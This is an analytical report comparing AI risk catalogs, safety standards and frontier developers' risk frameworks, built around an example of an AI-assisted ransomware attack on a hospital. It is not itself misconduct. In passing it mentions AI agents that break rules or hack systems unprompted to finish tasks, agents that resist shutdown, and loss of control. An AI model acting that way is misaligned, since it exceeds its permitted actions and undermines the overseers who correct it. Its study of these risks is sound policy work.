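The taxonomy's worker surveillance entry comes from Biden's order, which said that employers and others should not deploy AI in ways that "encourage undue worker surveillance". The researchers listed this as a level-4 risk. At level 3, they grouped it under "Disempowering workers" with three other risks from the same sentence, on workers' rights, job quality and disruption of the labor force. That category belongs to "Economic harm" at level 2 and "Societal risks" at level 1. None of the 13 company policy sets or other regulations in the study mentioned any of the four risks. Trump has since revoked the order, so these entries are no longer based on any policy in force among the documents the researchers read. The researchers planned to update the taxonomy as policies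 changed.

The total of 314 needs to be read as carefully as MIT's 1,725. The taxonomy pairs every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and caste, which accounts for 60 risks. Pairings of privacy violations with types of sensitive data account for another 72. Together, these 132 combinations make up 42% of the taxonomy. They help testers, who might otherwise check a model for racial discrimination and forget about caste, but they are a poor measure of how many dangers lawmakers and companies have recognized.

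### What the comparison found

Every set of company policies mentioned harassment, privacy violations, sensitive data and other unlawful activities. More than ten of the 13 covered each of the three standard concerns of computer security, which are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. Only six explicitly covered "Autonomous unsafe operation of systems", the use of AI models in autonomous systems without a human in the loop. One set, from the image-model company Stability AI, mentioned non-consensual nudity.

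Company policies that agree at one level of detail often differ at the next. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* divides harassment into 11 specific forms, including bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). No company named more than six. Under "Celebrating suffering", Mistral banned the denial of well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, while DeepSeek and Baidu banned whitewashing wars of aggression. A table of level-3 categories would show the three companies in agreement. This is direct evidence against the claim of full comparability, and the researchers themselves warn that alignment on broad categories may be superficial. Their remedy is more detail, which does let readers see the disagreement.

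Governments' lists were shorter than the companies' combined list. EU and Chinese rules each addressed 23 of the 45 level-3 categories, but the mandatory requirements of the EU's AI Act addressed only seven. The paper is inconsistent about how many categories the EU, the US and China share, since it states seven but lists ten.

DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the level-3 categories, with a brief mention counting as half. The paper gives two reasons not to read this as a safety ranking. First, the percentage measures what a policy mentions, not what the company does about it. Second, DeepSeek had the widest coverage partly because it operated in all three jurisdictions, including China, where regulators require companies to suppress content such as "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity". The researchers call that censorship. Many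 people would think better of a company that scored lower because it refused to forbid such speech.

The choice of companies also makes the industry's usage rules look more detailed than they are overall. The researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because their rules were too general to add new categories. That makes sense for building a taxonomy, but it means the 13 sets come from developers with unusually detailed rules.

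### Forbidden uses are not threat models

The 16 company documents used in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* are acceptable use policies, terms of service or model licenses, all of which set out what users may not do. The paper excludes responsible scaling policies and preparedness policies, now usually called frontier safety frameworks. The researchers wanted risks that companies legally prohibit, because those are the easiest to compare with prohibitions in law.

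The choice suits that purpose, but it limits what readers can learn from the taxonomy about catastrophic harm. A usage policy can cover the hospital attack with one line that forbids users to create malware. That line applies equally to the ransomware gang and a bored teenager, whether or not the model is any good at writing malware. The developer can therefore write it without forming the views about capability, uplift and the number of people who might die that largely make up a threat model.

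Usage rules are also unlikely to produce categories for risks that don't involve misuse by a person. If an AI agent breaks a rule to finish a harmless task on time, as in the scenario that *PropensityBench* tests, the person who assigned the task has still complied with every policy. Similarly, the figure of six out of 13 counts the policy sets that restricted people from putting AI in charge of risky systems, not the developers that had studied whether their models might escape control. Anthropic and OpenAI both had policies on dangerous capabilities by the end of 2023, but the study excluded those policies.

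Bans are also hard to enforce once anyone can download a model, because the developer cannot revoke offenders' access. A long list of forbidden uses is weak evidence about the remaining risk, especially for such models.

The taxonomy is still useful for testing, because a list of forbidden requests is easy to turn into prompts that a model should refuse. Researchers have since built a safety benchmark on its categories. The EU's AI Act had no code of practice when the study appeared, but the EU has since published one with its own list of severe risks.

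### A thousand governance documents

AIR 2024 covered eight government policies. In April 2026, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), announced a comparison of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents. CSET researchers worked with the MIT team to map the documents to MIT's 24 risk subdomains, as well as to economic sectors, stages of AI development and other dimensions. The documents come from an archive called AGORA. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, presents the archive partly as an answer to a lack of shared concepts for describing AI rules.

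CSET and MIT used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the documents, choosing it after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. For each document, the model gave each risk a coverage score from 1 to 3. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which reuses the results, good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description. The score therefore measures how much a document discusses a risk, so a long preamble about privacy could score highly even if it doesn't require anyone to protect privacy.

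Six documents provide little evidence that a classifier with 24 subdomains is reliable, and several of those subdomains are rare in law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, says that a systematic validation study is still under way and that users should treat the patterns as indicative.

The most widely covered subdomains were attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentrated power and environmental harm. Yet experts in the Delphi survey ranked concentrated power second among their top concerns. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that lawmakers may prioritize risks that fit established regulatory concepts, or for which technical and legal tools already exist.

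Governance failure should probably come off the first list. An older version of the dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the language model did not interpret the category accurately enough for anyone to rely on the category's high rank. The newer page omits that warning but includes another, that the model tends to find too much coverage in texts that use governance-related language, as almost all texts in an archive of governance documents do.

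The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents tended to omit risks specific to frontier AI or cover them at only a few stages of an AI system's life, and that they mentioned risks most often in connection with deployment and monitoring. Most documents referred to "AI systems" or "AI models" in general. This wording suits a law that has to last, but it gives a developer little help in deciding which attack to model or which capability to test.

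The archive also supports only limited conclusions about the law, because most of its documents are American, federal and in English, and many never took effect. Of the documents that the language model classed as binding law, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts 43% as enacted, 46% as defunct and the rest as proposals. Most of the 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 came from National Defense Authorization Acts, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*. This may help explain why national security was among the three best-covered sectors in the pilot.

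A smaller comparison, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, takes enforcement into account. It scores 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for a risk that an instrument does not address to 3 for one with both rules and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64. Companies' own safety policies, which were among the instruments, had the strongest coverage of frontier risks. The scores depend on the single author's reading.

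## How ISO/IEC standards define risk and its parts

Standards bodies define "risk", whereas a law or company policy can forbid malware or worker surveillance without defining the word. AI governance draws on two standard definitions, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

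ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what an organization expected, so it can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which guides people who write safety standards, defines risk by combining how likely harm is to occur with how severe it would be. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act with ISO's vocabulary and shows that the Act defines risk in nearly the same words as Guide 51.

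### A lost contract

Suppose a company sells AI triage software to a hospital that might not renew its contract. This is a risk under ISO 31000, because the company wants the revenue and can't be sure of getting it. It isn't a risk under Guide 51, because losing a customer doesn't injure anyone or damage anything.

The software might also send a seriously ill patient home. Guide 51 covers that. ISO 31000 covers it if it affects the company's objectives, which it usually would, because the company could be sued or has made patient safety an objective. But the company chooses its objectives, so its assessment could omit an injury to a stranger that never costs the company anything.

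| Possible outcome | ISO 31000 | Guide 51 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier loses the hospital contract | Yes | No | No |
| The software sends a seriously ill patient home | If it affects the organization's objectives | Yes | Yes |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race | If it affects the organization's objectives | No | Yes, as harm to a fundamental right |
| The software cuts waiting times more than expected | Yes, as a positive effect | No | No |

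The catalogs differ in the same way. NIST's general framework adapts its definition from ISO 31000 and allows for positive effects, though all twelve entries in its generative AI profile describe negative ones. The MIT repository defines risk in terms of an "unfortunate occurrence", which excludes positive effects but, read literally, includes the lost contract.

### The parts of a risk

Both documents also name the parts of a risk. Here are the terms applied to the ransomware attack on a hospital.

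| ISO 31000 term | Guide 51 term | In the hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Hazard | An AI model that can exploit a flaw in the patient portal |
| None | Hazardous situation | The portal is open to the internet, and a gang has the model |
| Event | Hazardous event | The gang breaks in and encrypts the records |
| Consequence | Harm | For ISO 31000, whatever affects an organization's objectives; for Guide 51, injured patients and damaged property |
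| Likelihood | Probability of occurrence of harm | The chance of this happening in a year |
| Control | Risk reduction measure | Patching the portal, keeping backups, making the model refuse |

The "consequence" row depends on whose risk it is. ISO 31000 covers risks that organizations face, so the hospital, its insurer and the AI developer would each fill in that row differently. The developer might write "lawsuits and bad publicity", which fits the definition but doesn't help anyone trying to protect patients. Golpayegani and colleagues encountered this problem when they turned ISO's terms into a machine-readable ontology. They added a separate concept, "impact", for effects on individuals, groups, society and the environment.

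ISO chose "likelihood" over "probability" because English speakers tend to take "probability" as a mathematical term. A likelihood can be a number or a word such as "rare". Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's free online vocabulary, warns of a translation problem, since the French *risque* can also mean a hazard.

Guide 51 is the more useful of the two on probability. It makes the chance of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. To take invented numbers, suppose a fifth of hospitals run the outdated portal, gangs break into a tenth of those each year, and in half of the break-ins staff can't restore the records in time to prevent injury. Multiplying these gives a 1% yearly chance of injury at a hospital picked at random. Better backups that cut the last figure from a half to a tenth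 would bring it down to 0.2%, with no change to the AI model. (The multiplication is a simplification, since Guide 51 gives no formula.)

The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A "safe" product can therefore still hurt someone. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" or "safety" to describe a product where the word adds no information, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

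### What the four AI standards supply

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines terms for AI itself. For example, an AI developer is an organization or entity concerned with developing AI services and products. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed, then puts it on the market or into service under the provider's own name. A hospital that commissions a triage tool and runs it under its own name could be a provider without developing anything, so swapping one term for the other can change who has to do the risk assessment.

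ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. An organization identifies risks, analyzes them, decides which need attention, treats those, and monitors risks over time. Golpayegani and colleagues found that they didn't need to change their ontology's concepts when the standard was published, because it relies on definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, ISO 31000 and ISO 31073, ISO's general risk vocabulary.

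ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organization runs its AI work. The requirements include assessing risks and assessing impacts on people. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing impacts. It covers how an AI system and its foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and societies, including many of the people that the organizational definition of risk tends to leave out. One of its annexes classifies harms and benefits.

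Of the four, 23894 and 42001 list AI risk sources, both in annexes and under much the same seven headings:

- complexity of the environment, as when a self-driving car meets a situation its developers did not foresee
- lack of transparency and explainability
- level of automation
- machine learning, including poor training data
- hardware faults
- problems in the system's life cycle, such as flawed design or neglected maintenance
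- technology readiness, meaning how mature the technology is

These are properties of a system or of how people build and run it. They would help the triage company find weaknesses in its own product. None of the headings names an attacker, and a developer worried about the ransomware gang would find little there to start from.

### Why Europe is writing its own risk standard

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonized standards. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then bear the burden of proving that the company violated the requirements.

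The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's science service, explains why it would not be enough for two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to adopt the ISO/IEC texts unchanged. Its main objection is to the definition of risk, because existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organizations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The standards also focus more on the organization than on the product, and many do not address generative AI. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain only guidance, so they cannot give a legal presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

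The replacement standard for risk management is the draft prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft states that it is "not intended" for "managing risk faced by organizations", which is the scope of ISO 31000. It still draws on ISO work. Its definition of risk management is adapted from an ISO/IEC guide on medical devices, and its "risk management file", the record of the whole process, comes from the ISO standard that medical device makers use. ISO already had standards for both organizational risk and medical device risk, and the earlier AI standards had followed the organizational approach.

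Unlike Guide 51, the draft covers harm to fundamental rights, so it applies to the discriminatory hiring tool. It is narrower than Guide 51 on damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure, which it counts only where this can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for the risks they will accept, but it does not specify acceptable levels. A five-page annex gives examples that connect hazards to risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms, which is closer to a threat model than anything in ISO 31000.

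Progress has been slow. The Commission made its first request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then a second with a deadline of August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version of prEN 18228 that December and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. The text is still a draft; national bodies began collecting comments in May 2026, and Germany's consultation closed on November 11.

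Its companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, has progressed faster. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 12, 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to October 14, so companies can already get a presumption of conformity for how they manage quality, but not yet for how they assess risk.

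The delay has affected the law. A July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason the rules were more burdensome than expected. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Outsiders also find the drafting of the standards hard to follow. On November 27, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

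Even when finished, prEN 18228 would have little effect on frontier developers. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems and excludes the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which fall under the separate code of practice. The standard would apply to the triage software, including any general-purpose model inside it, but not to a chatbot developer's general duty to ask whether criminals could use its model against the hospital.

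### How well the terms serve threat modeling

The terms are exact, and an analyst can use them to ask of any catalog entry what the hazard is, who is exposed to it, which event turns it into harm, and how someone could limit the damage. Two developers who answered those questions for "cyber" would learn more about each other's concerns than they could from the heading alone.

These definitions still leave out much of a threat model. ISO 31000 and Guide 51 have no terms for an attacker's skill, money or patience. An "event" can be any step of an attack, but the definitions don't require the analyst to list all the steps or look for the hardest one. They also don't supply a baseline, so uplift has no obvious place in them. ISO 31073 adds "threat" and "vulnerability", which helps with the missing attacker terms. The European draft helps a little more because its notes allow for intentional,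 foreseeable misuse.

The bigger difficulty is with catastrophes that have never happened. Under Guide 51, drafters should consider unintended uses that are predictable from "the collective experience" of a product's users. That works for helmets and slip-resistant floors, two of the guide's examples, but nobody has collective experience of a novice making a pathogen with a chatbot's help, or of an AI agent that resists being shut down. The standards describe how to process such a risk once somebody has thought of it, but their definitions and seven risk sources do little to help anyone identify it or trace how it would unfold.

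*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* similarly argues that 42001 requires organizations to assess impacts but offers limited guidance on breaking a word like "fairness" into things an auditor can measure. Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in pointing this out, but the gap is a real problem for anyone testing a model.

### Paywalls and certificates

A common vocabulary has to be accessible. The MIT repository is free to copy, but most ISO standards and their European counterparts cost money. *AI Risk Management* (2026), the listing for prEN 18228 from the German standards institute DIN, gives a price from €173.40 for a draft. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists "unjustifiable costs" among the challenges facing the AI Act's standards.

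The objection is weaker for definitions than for the rest of the text. ISO's free preview of ISO 31000 includes every term it defines, and AI Standards Hub's *Information technology* (2022) lists all of 22989 as free to access. Readers usually have to pay for the longer material, including the annexes of risk sources and hazards, which are the parts most like a catalog. Harmonized standards may become easier to get, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case brought partly by Public.Resource.Org, that the Commission should have released several of them. The court's reasoning was that these standards form part of EU law, and it does not extend to 23894.

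Defenders of the standards can reply that certification, which free catalogs lack, pushes companies to use the standards' terms. To be certified against 42001 by independent auditors, a company has to document its risk and impact assessments, even if its engineers would never otherwise have read the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. In Europe, the presumption of conformity gives companies another reason to adopt a standard's language.

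The reply holds for the process and for words like "risk" and "control". It is much weaker for the content of a threat model, because the company sets its own criteria and the auditor checks that it has a method for assessing risk and follows it. 23894 and 42005 are guidance, so nobody can be certified against them. The list of risk sources in 42001 is in an informative annex, so a company can be certified without using any of its seven headings.

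## Capabilities, hazards, harms and causes in the same list

ISO/IEC Guide 51 has separate names for a hazard, the event that sets it off and the harm that follows. General catalogs of AI risk tend to list all three as "risks", along with the conditions that make them more likely. NIST acknowledges that it labels each of its twelve risks by "outcome, object, or source", so its list includes both risks *to* something, such as data privacy, and risks *of* or *from* something, such as confabulation.

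Slattery and colleagues describe their Domain Taxonomy as a catalog of hazards and harms, and have a separate taxonomy for causes. But the Domain Taxonomy also includes causes. Competitive dynamics, one of its 24 subdomains, is defined as a race between developers "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", which makes it a cause of another risk.

### From cause to harm

The differences are easier to see in a chain that runs from cause to capability to hazardous event to harm, where a cause is any condition that makes the later links more likely. In the ransomware attack on a hospital, the cause is a hurried developer's release of a model with weak safeguards. The capability is the model's ability to exploit a flaw in the patient portal. The hazardous event is a gang using the model to break in and encrypt the records, and the harm is the suffering of patients whose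 treatment comes late.

Here are eight real catalog entries, placed on that chain.

| Entry | Catalog | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | MIT | Cause | Developers in a race may release unsafe systems |
| Governance failure | MIT | Cause | Weak oversight lets other problems through |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | MIT | Cause | People can't find and correct a model's errors |
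| Dangerous capabilities | MIT | Capability | The model can hack, deceive or help design weapons, whoever uses it |
| Confabulation | NIST | Event | The model states a falsehood, which does damage if someone acts on it |
| Malware | AIR 2024 | Event | Someone uses a model to make or spread malicious software |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | MIT | Event and harm | The label runs from the attack to its victims |
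| Environmental impacts | NIST | Harm | Computing damages ecosystems |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, lack of transparency could also belong later in the chain, because it can stop people from noticing that something has already gone wrong.

The chain also branches, so the number of entries depends on which stage a list records. Suppose one hacking capability makes three kinds of attack possible, and each attack leads to its own two kinds of harm. A list of capabilities would have one entry for this danger, a list of attacks three, and a list of harms six. A list that mixed all of them would have ten entries for the same danger.

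### The hospital attack in three catalogs

The MIT rule of choosing the single most relevant subdomain puts the hospital attack under cyberattacks and weapons, but coding each part of the attack separately gives a different result.

| Part of the attack | MIT | NIST | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer rushes the release | Competitive dynamics | None | None |
| The model can exploit the portal | Dangerous capabilities | Information security | None |
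| The gang breaks in and encrypts the records | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Information security | Security risks (integrity, availability), including malware |
| The gang copies patient records | Compromise of privacy | Data privacy | Security risks (confidentiality); privacy |
| The gang demands a ransom | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Criminal activities |
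| Patients get worse because care is late | None | None | None |

One attack falls under five of the 24 MIT subdomains, three of the twelve NIST risks and three of the 16 second-level headings in AIR 2024. But none of the catalogs has a heading for injury to patients, the harm that matters most to a hospital, so a company could address every entry in the table without considering how many people might die. The closest match is the phrase "mass harm" at the end of the MIT label for cyberattacks.

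The AIR 2024 column has two blanks near the top because *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* drew mainly on rules about how people may use AI.

Dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks were hard enough to separate that Saeri and colleagues added a footnote about the boundary to their survey of experts. It places a harm under cyberattacks and weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from any of misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that the two categories overlap in practice, and that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

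The rule is hard to apply to the hospital attack. It requires a gang, so it goes under cyberattacks. But an AI agent could use the same skill to break into the same portal if that were the quickest way to finish a task, so the skill goes under dangerous capabilities. A tester would measure the skill with the same hacking exercises in both cases.

A single label can also cover different kinds of cases. Data privacy appears in all three of NIST's optional groups, since a chatbot can leak a record by accident and a thief can steal one on purpose. The MIT subdomain for dangerous capabilities includes deceiving people, hacking and self-proliferation, and a developer would need a different test for each.

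Mixing these kinds of entry affects claims about coverage. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a taxonomy of AI risks derived from Reddit comments and reports a manual check of how much of the MIT taxonomy it covers. Two of the Reddit taxonomy's entries, on cybersecurity vulnerabilities and AI-assisted malware, count toward both "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". Malware that criminals write with AI fits poorly under the first subdomain, which is about attacks on AI systems, though an entry on prompt injection would justify counting that subdomain as covered anyway. Competitive dynamics counts as partially covered because of an entry on misleading claims and vendor hype, which are at most symptoms of a race. Readers can't tell from the number of subdomains covered how loosely some entries fit.

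In the MIT database, socioeconomic and environmental harm accounts for 19% of coded entries, but that figure includes competitive dynamics and governance failure, which are causes. It therefore doesn't measure the share of harms in the literature that are socioeconomic or environmental.

### Does a list of risks need a common unit?

These examples suggest an argument against counting or ranking catalog entries at all:

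1. Comparing entries requires a common unit.
2. The catalogs don't have one.
3. Therefore nobody can count or rank their entries against each other.

Entries of different kinds can be ranked if they share a measure, but adding their numbers together also requires that the entries don't overlap. For example, a health ministry can estimate how many deaths involve smoking and how many involve heart attacks, and rank the two. Adding the two numbers would count some deaths twice, because many smokers die of heart attacks.

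Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues rated risks on a shared severity scale, so the tie between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics may show that they expect about as much harm to involve one as the other. But if competition leads a developer to release a dangerous model, the same deaths could count under both headings. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm.

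The ratings don't show how much the risks overlap, which makes a big difference to any total. If the 18 risks that experts put at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, even counting each risk at only 10%. If the experts were mostly describing one catastrophe under 18 names, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

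The second premise, that the catalogs have no common unit, is true of the MIT and NIST lists but less true of AIR 2024, where most entries are things that a rule restricts. But as AIR 2024's many paired entries show, entries of the same kind can differ greatly in size, so a usable unit would have to specify both kind and size.

The conclusion is therefore too strong. A ranking is defensible if readers know what it measures and remember that the entries overlap, but totals and coverage percentages are much harder to defend.

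Supporters of mixed lists reasonably reply that a checklist needs no common unit. A pilot may check the fuel, the weather and the paperwork before takeoff without adding them up. The mixture also helps, because a developer who asked only about capabilities could overlook a supplier whose data nobody had vetted. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organizations show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain, and a mixed list suits that use. It doesn't suit a company's report that it has covered 20 of 24 subdomains, because that count treats different kinds of items as equal units.

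Another reply is that multiple labels do no harm if the catalog declares them. Librarians give a book several subject headings and still count it once. An analyst could likewise count each attack scenario once and attach every label that applies. In the MIT database, however, Slattery and colleagues code a risk only once even when it fits two domains, as they recognize AI-generated disinformation does with misinformation and misuse. This avoids double counting any one entry but hides the overlap from anyone who filters by domain.

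A catalog could avoid mixing causes, capabilities and harms in one list by describing each risk along several separate dimensions. The MIT team's Causal Taxonomy does some of this by recording who acts, with what intent and when. Two other projects go further.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts risks by how the harm begins. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. NIST's optional grouping comes from an earlier report in the series.

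The 2026 edition has eight topics in three groups:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks
- **Malfunctions:** reliability challenges; loss of control
- **Systemic risks:** labor market impacts; risks to human autonomy

In malicious use, a person wants to do something harmful and the AI system helps. In a malfunction, the system behaves in a way people did not want. The two systemic topics concern the effects of many people and companies adopting AI, which can be damaging even if nobody means harm and every system works.

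The hospital attack falls under malicious use. It touches two topics in that group, since the report discusses blackmail under criminal activity and hacking under cyberattacks. An agent that broke into the hospital on its own initiative would fall under malfunctions. The grouping therefore separates two cases that need different safeguards, because refusing criminals' requests does not stop an agent from breaking in unprompted.

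The report's chapters help as much as its three groups, because Bengio and colleagues discuss capabilities, risks and risk management in separate chapters. As a result, "dangerous capabilities" is not listed as a risk beside the attacks that such capabilities make possible. None of the eight headings is a cause in the way competitive dynamics is.

The eight topics still mix events, such as cyberattacks, with effects on people, such as labor market impacts. The list is also deliberately short, since this edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included. A company that used it as a complete checklist would have no heading for a chatbot that reveals a patient's record.

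The groups also sometimes overlap. A hospital's chatbot might give dangerous advice because it is unreliable, and patients might follow that advice because they have stopped making their own decisions. When NIST applied the earlier version, it also noted that some of its risks fit more than one group.

### Starting from the parts of an AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides up the AI system and the world around it. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft, breaking a possible accident into a sequence of events and estimating how likely each one is. This is harder for AI because a neural network lacks parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves.

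Their method starts from "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about risky subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology.
- **Affordances** are the conditions that let it act, such as its access to the internet and the controls on who can use it.
- **Impact domains** are where the damage occurs: individuals, society or the biosphere.

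The categories divide into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the categories, groups and aspects to be comprehensive, but the clusters and single hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that suit their own system. They recommend the MIT repository as one source of ideas. It doesn't matter for this purpose that the list mixes capabilities, hazards, harms and causes, because the assessor decides where each item belongs.

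Assessors then search for hazards in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect of the system to the highest level it could plausibly reach, hold everything else about the system constant, and ask what new harms become possible. "Bottleneck" here doesn't refer to the bottleneck steps in a threat model. In the hospital example, an assessor might leave the model's knowledge of hacking unchanged but give it unrestricted internet access. The gang might then no longer need a person to type commands.

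Next, assessors consider harm from both competence, where an AI system succeeds at something people don't want, and incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Ransomware that works as the gang intended is a competence hazard. If the gang's AI-written program had a bug that permanently destroyed the records, the AI's incompetence would also harm the hospital.

Finally, they look for combinations, such as Wisakanto and colleagues' example of advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system. Together, these three could allow attack planning that would not be possible with only two of them.

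The results go into a risk pathway with six elements. The hospital attack could look like this.

| Element | In the hospital attack |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The model's knowledge of software flaws |
| Hazard close to the source | The model helps a stranger bypass a security control |
| Intermediate steps | The gang enters through the patient portal, spreads and encrypts the records |
| Propagation operator (how a risk spreads or grows) | Targeted misuse |
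| Hazard close to the harm | Emergency care fails |
| Terminal aspect | Patients' bodies, with preventable deaths as the harm |

Items listed side by side in the MIT taxonomy have different roles here. The hacking skill is a source, the attack is a set of steps, and the injured patients are the endpoint. None of the three catalogs had a heading for those patients. Opacity about how a system reaches its decisions is a propagation operator here rather than a separate risk.

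The pathway also provides a common unit, because assessors rate whole scenarios. They give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a fixed table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card shows the highest level found for each group of aspects. If the hospital attack turns up under both hacking knowledge and internet access, its risk level doesn't double. But a system with ten scenarios at level 6 looks no worse on the card than a system with one, so assessors also need the accompanying matrix, which counts scenarios.

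As the last step, assessors can map each scenario to several of six societal dimensions, or to categories that a regulator or customer prefers. The hospital attack could count toward both "critical infrastructure failure" and "public health disintegration", and the scenario itself would stay on record.

The fix is weakest at the start of the causal chain. The method begins with an AI system, so it has an aspect for how a developer releases that system but none for the competition that made the developer rush. It lists governance among the things AI could damage, whereas the MIT subdomain treats governance failure as something that leaves other risks unmanaged. An analyst who wanted to include competition and governance failure as causes would have to add them.

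The ratings also depend heavily on judgment. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and concede that risk levels for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible. When team members still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest estimate, which guards against complacency but raises the ratings. When the paper appeared, the tool was an early spreadsheet in initial user testing. The paper reports feedback from expert reviewers, but no trial of whether separate teams reach the same ratings. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, have since called the approach "robust and defensible".

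## The risk categories that frontier AI developers track

Frontier AI developers use much shorter lists of risks than the general catalogs. OpenAI commits to assessing three categories and Google DeepMind five, whereas the MIT taxonomy has 24 subdomains. Even these short lists mix different kinds of entry. Automated AI research is a capability, harmful manipulation is an event, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is a cause.

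### Eight developers' lists

The first two rows below come from the companies' own documents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next five follow METR's comparison, updated in December 2025. That comparison includes no Chinese developer, so the last row uses the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the safety organization Concordia AI. The laboratory is a state-backed institute that builds its own models.

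| Developer | Policy and date | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development (R&D) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment |
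| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
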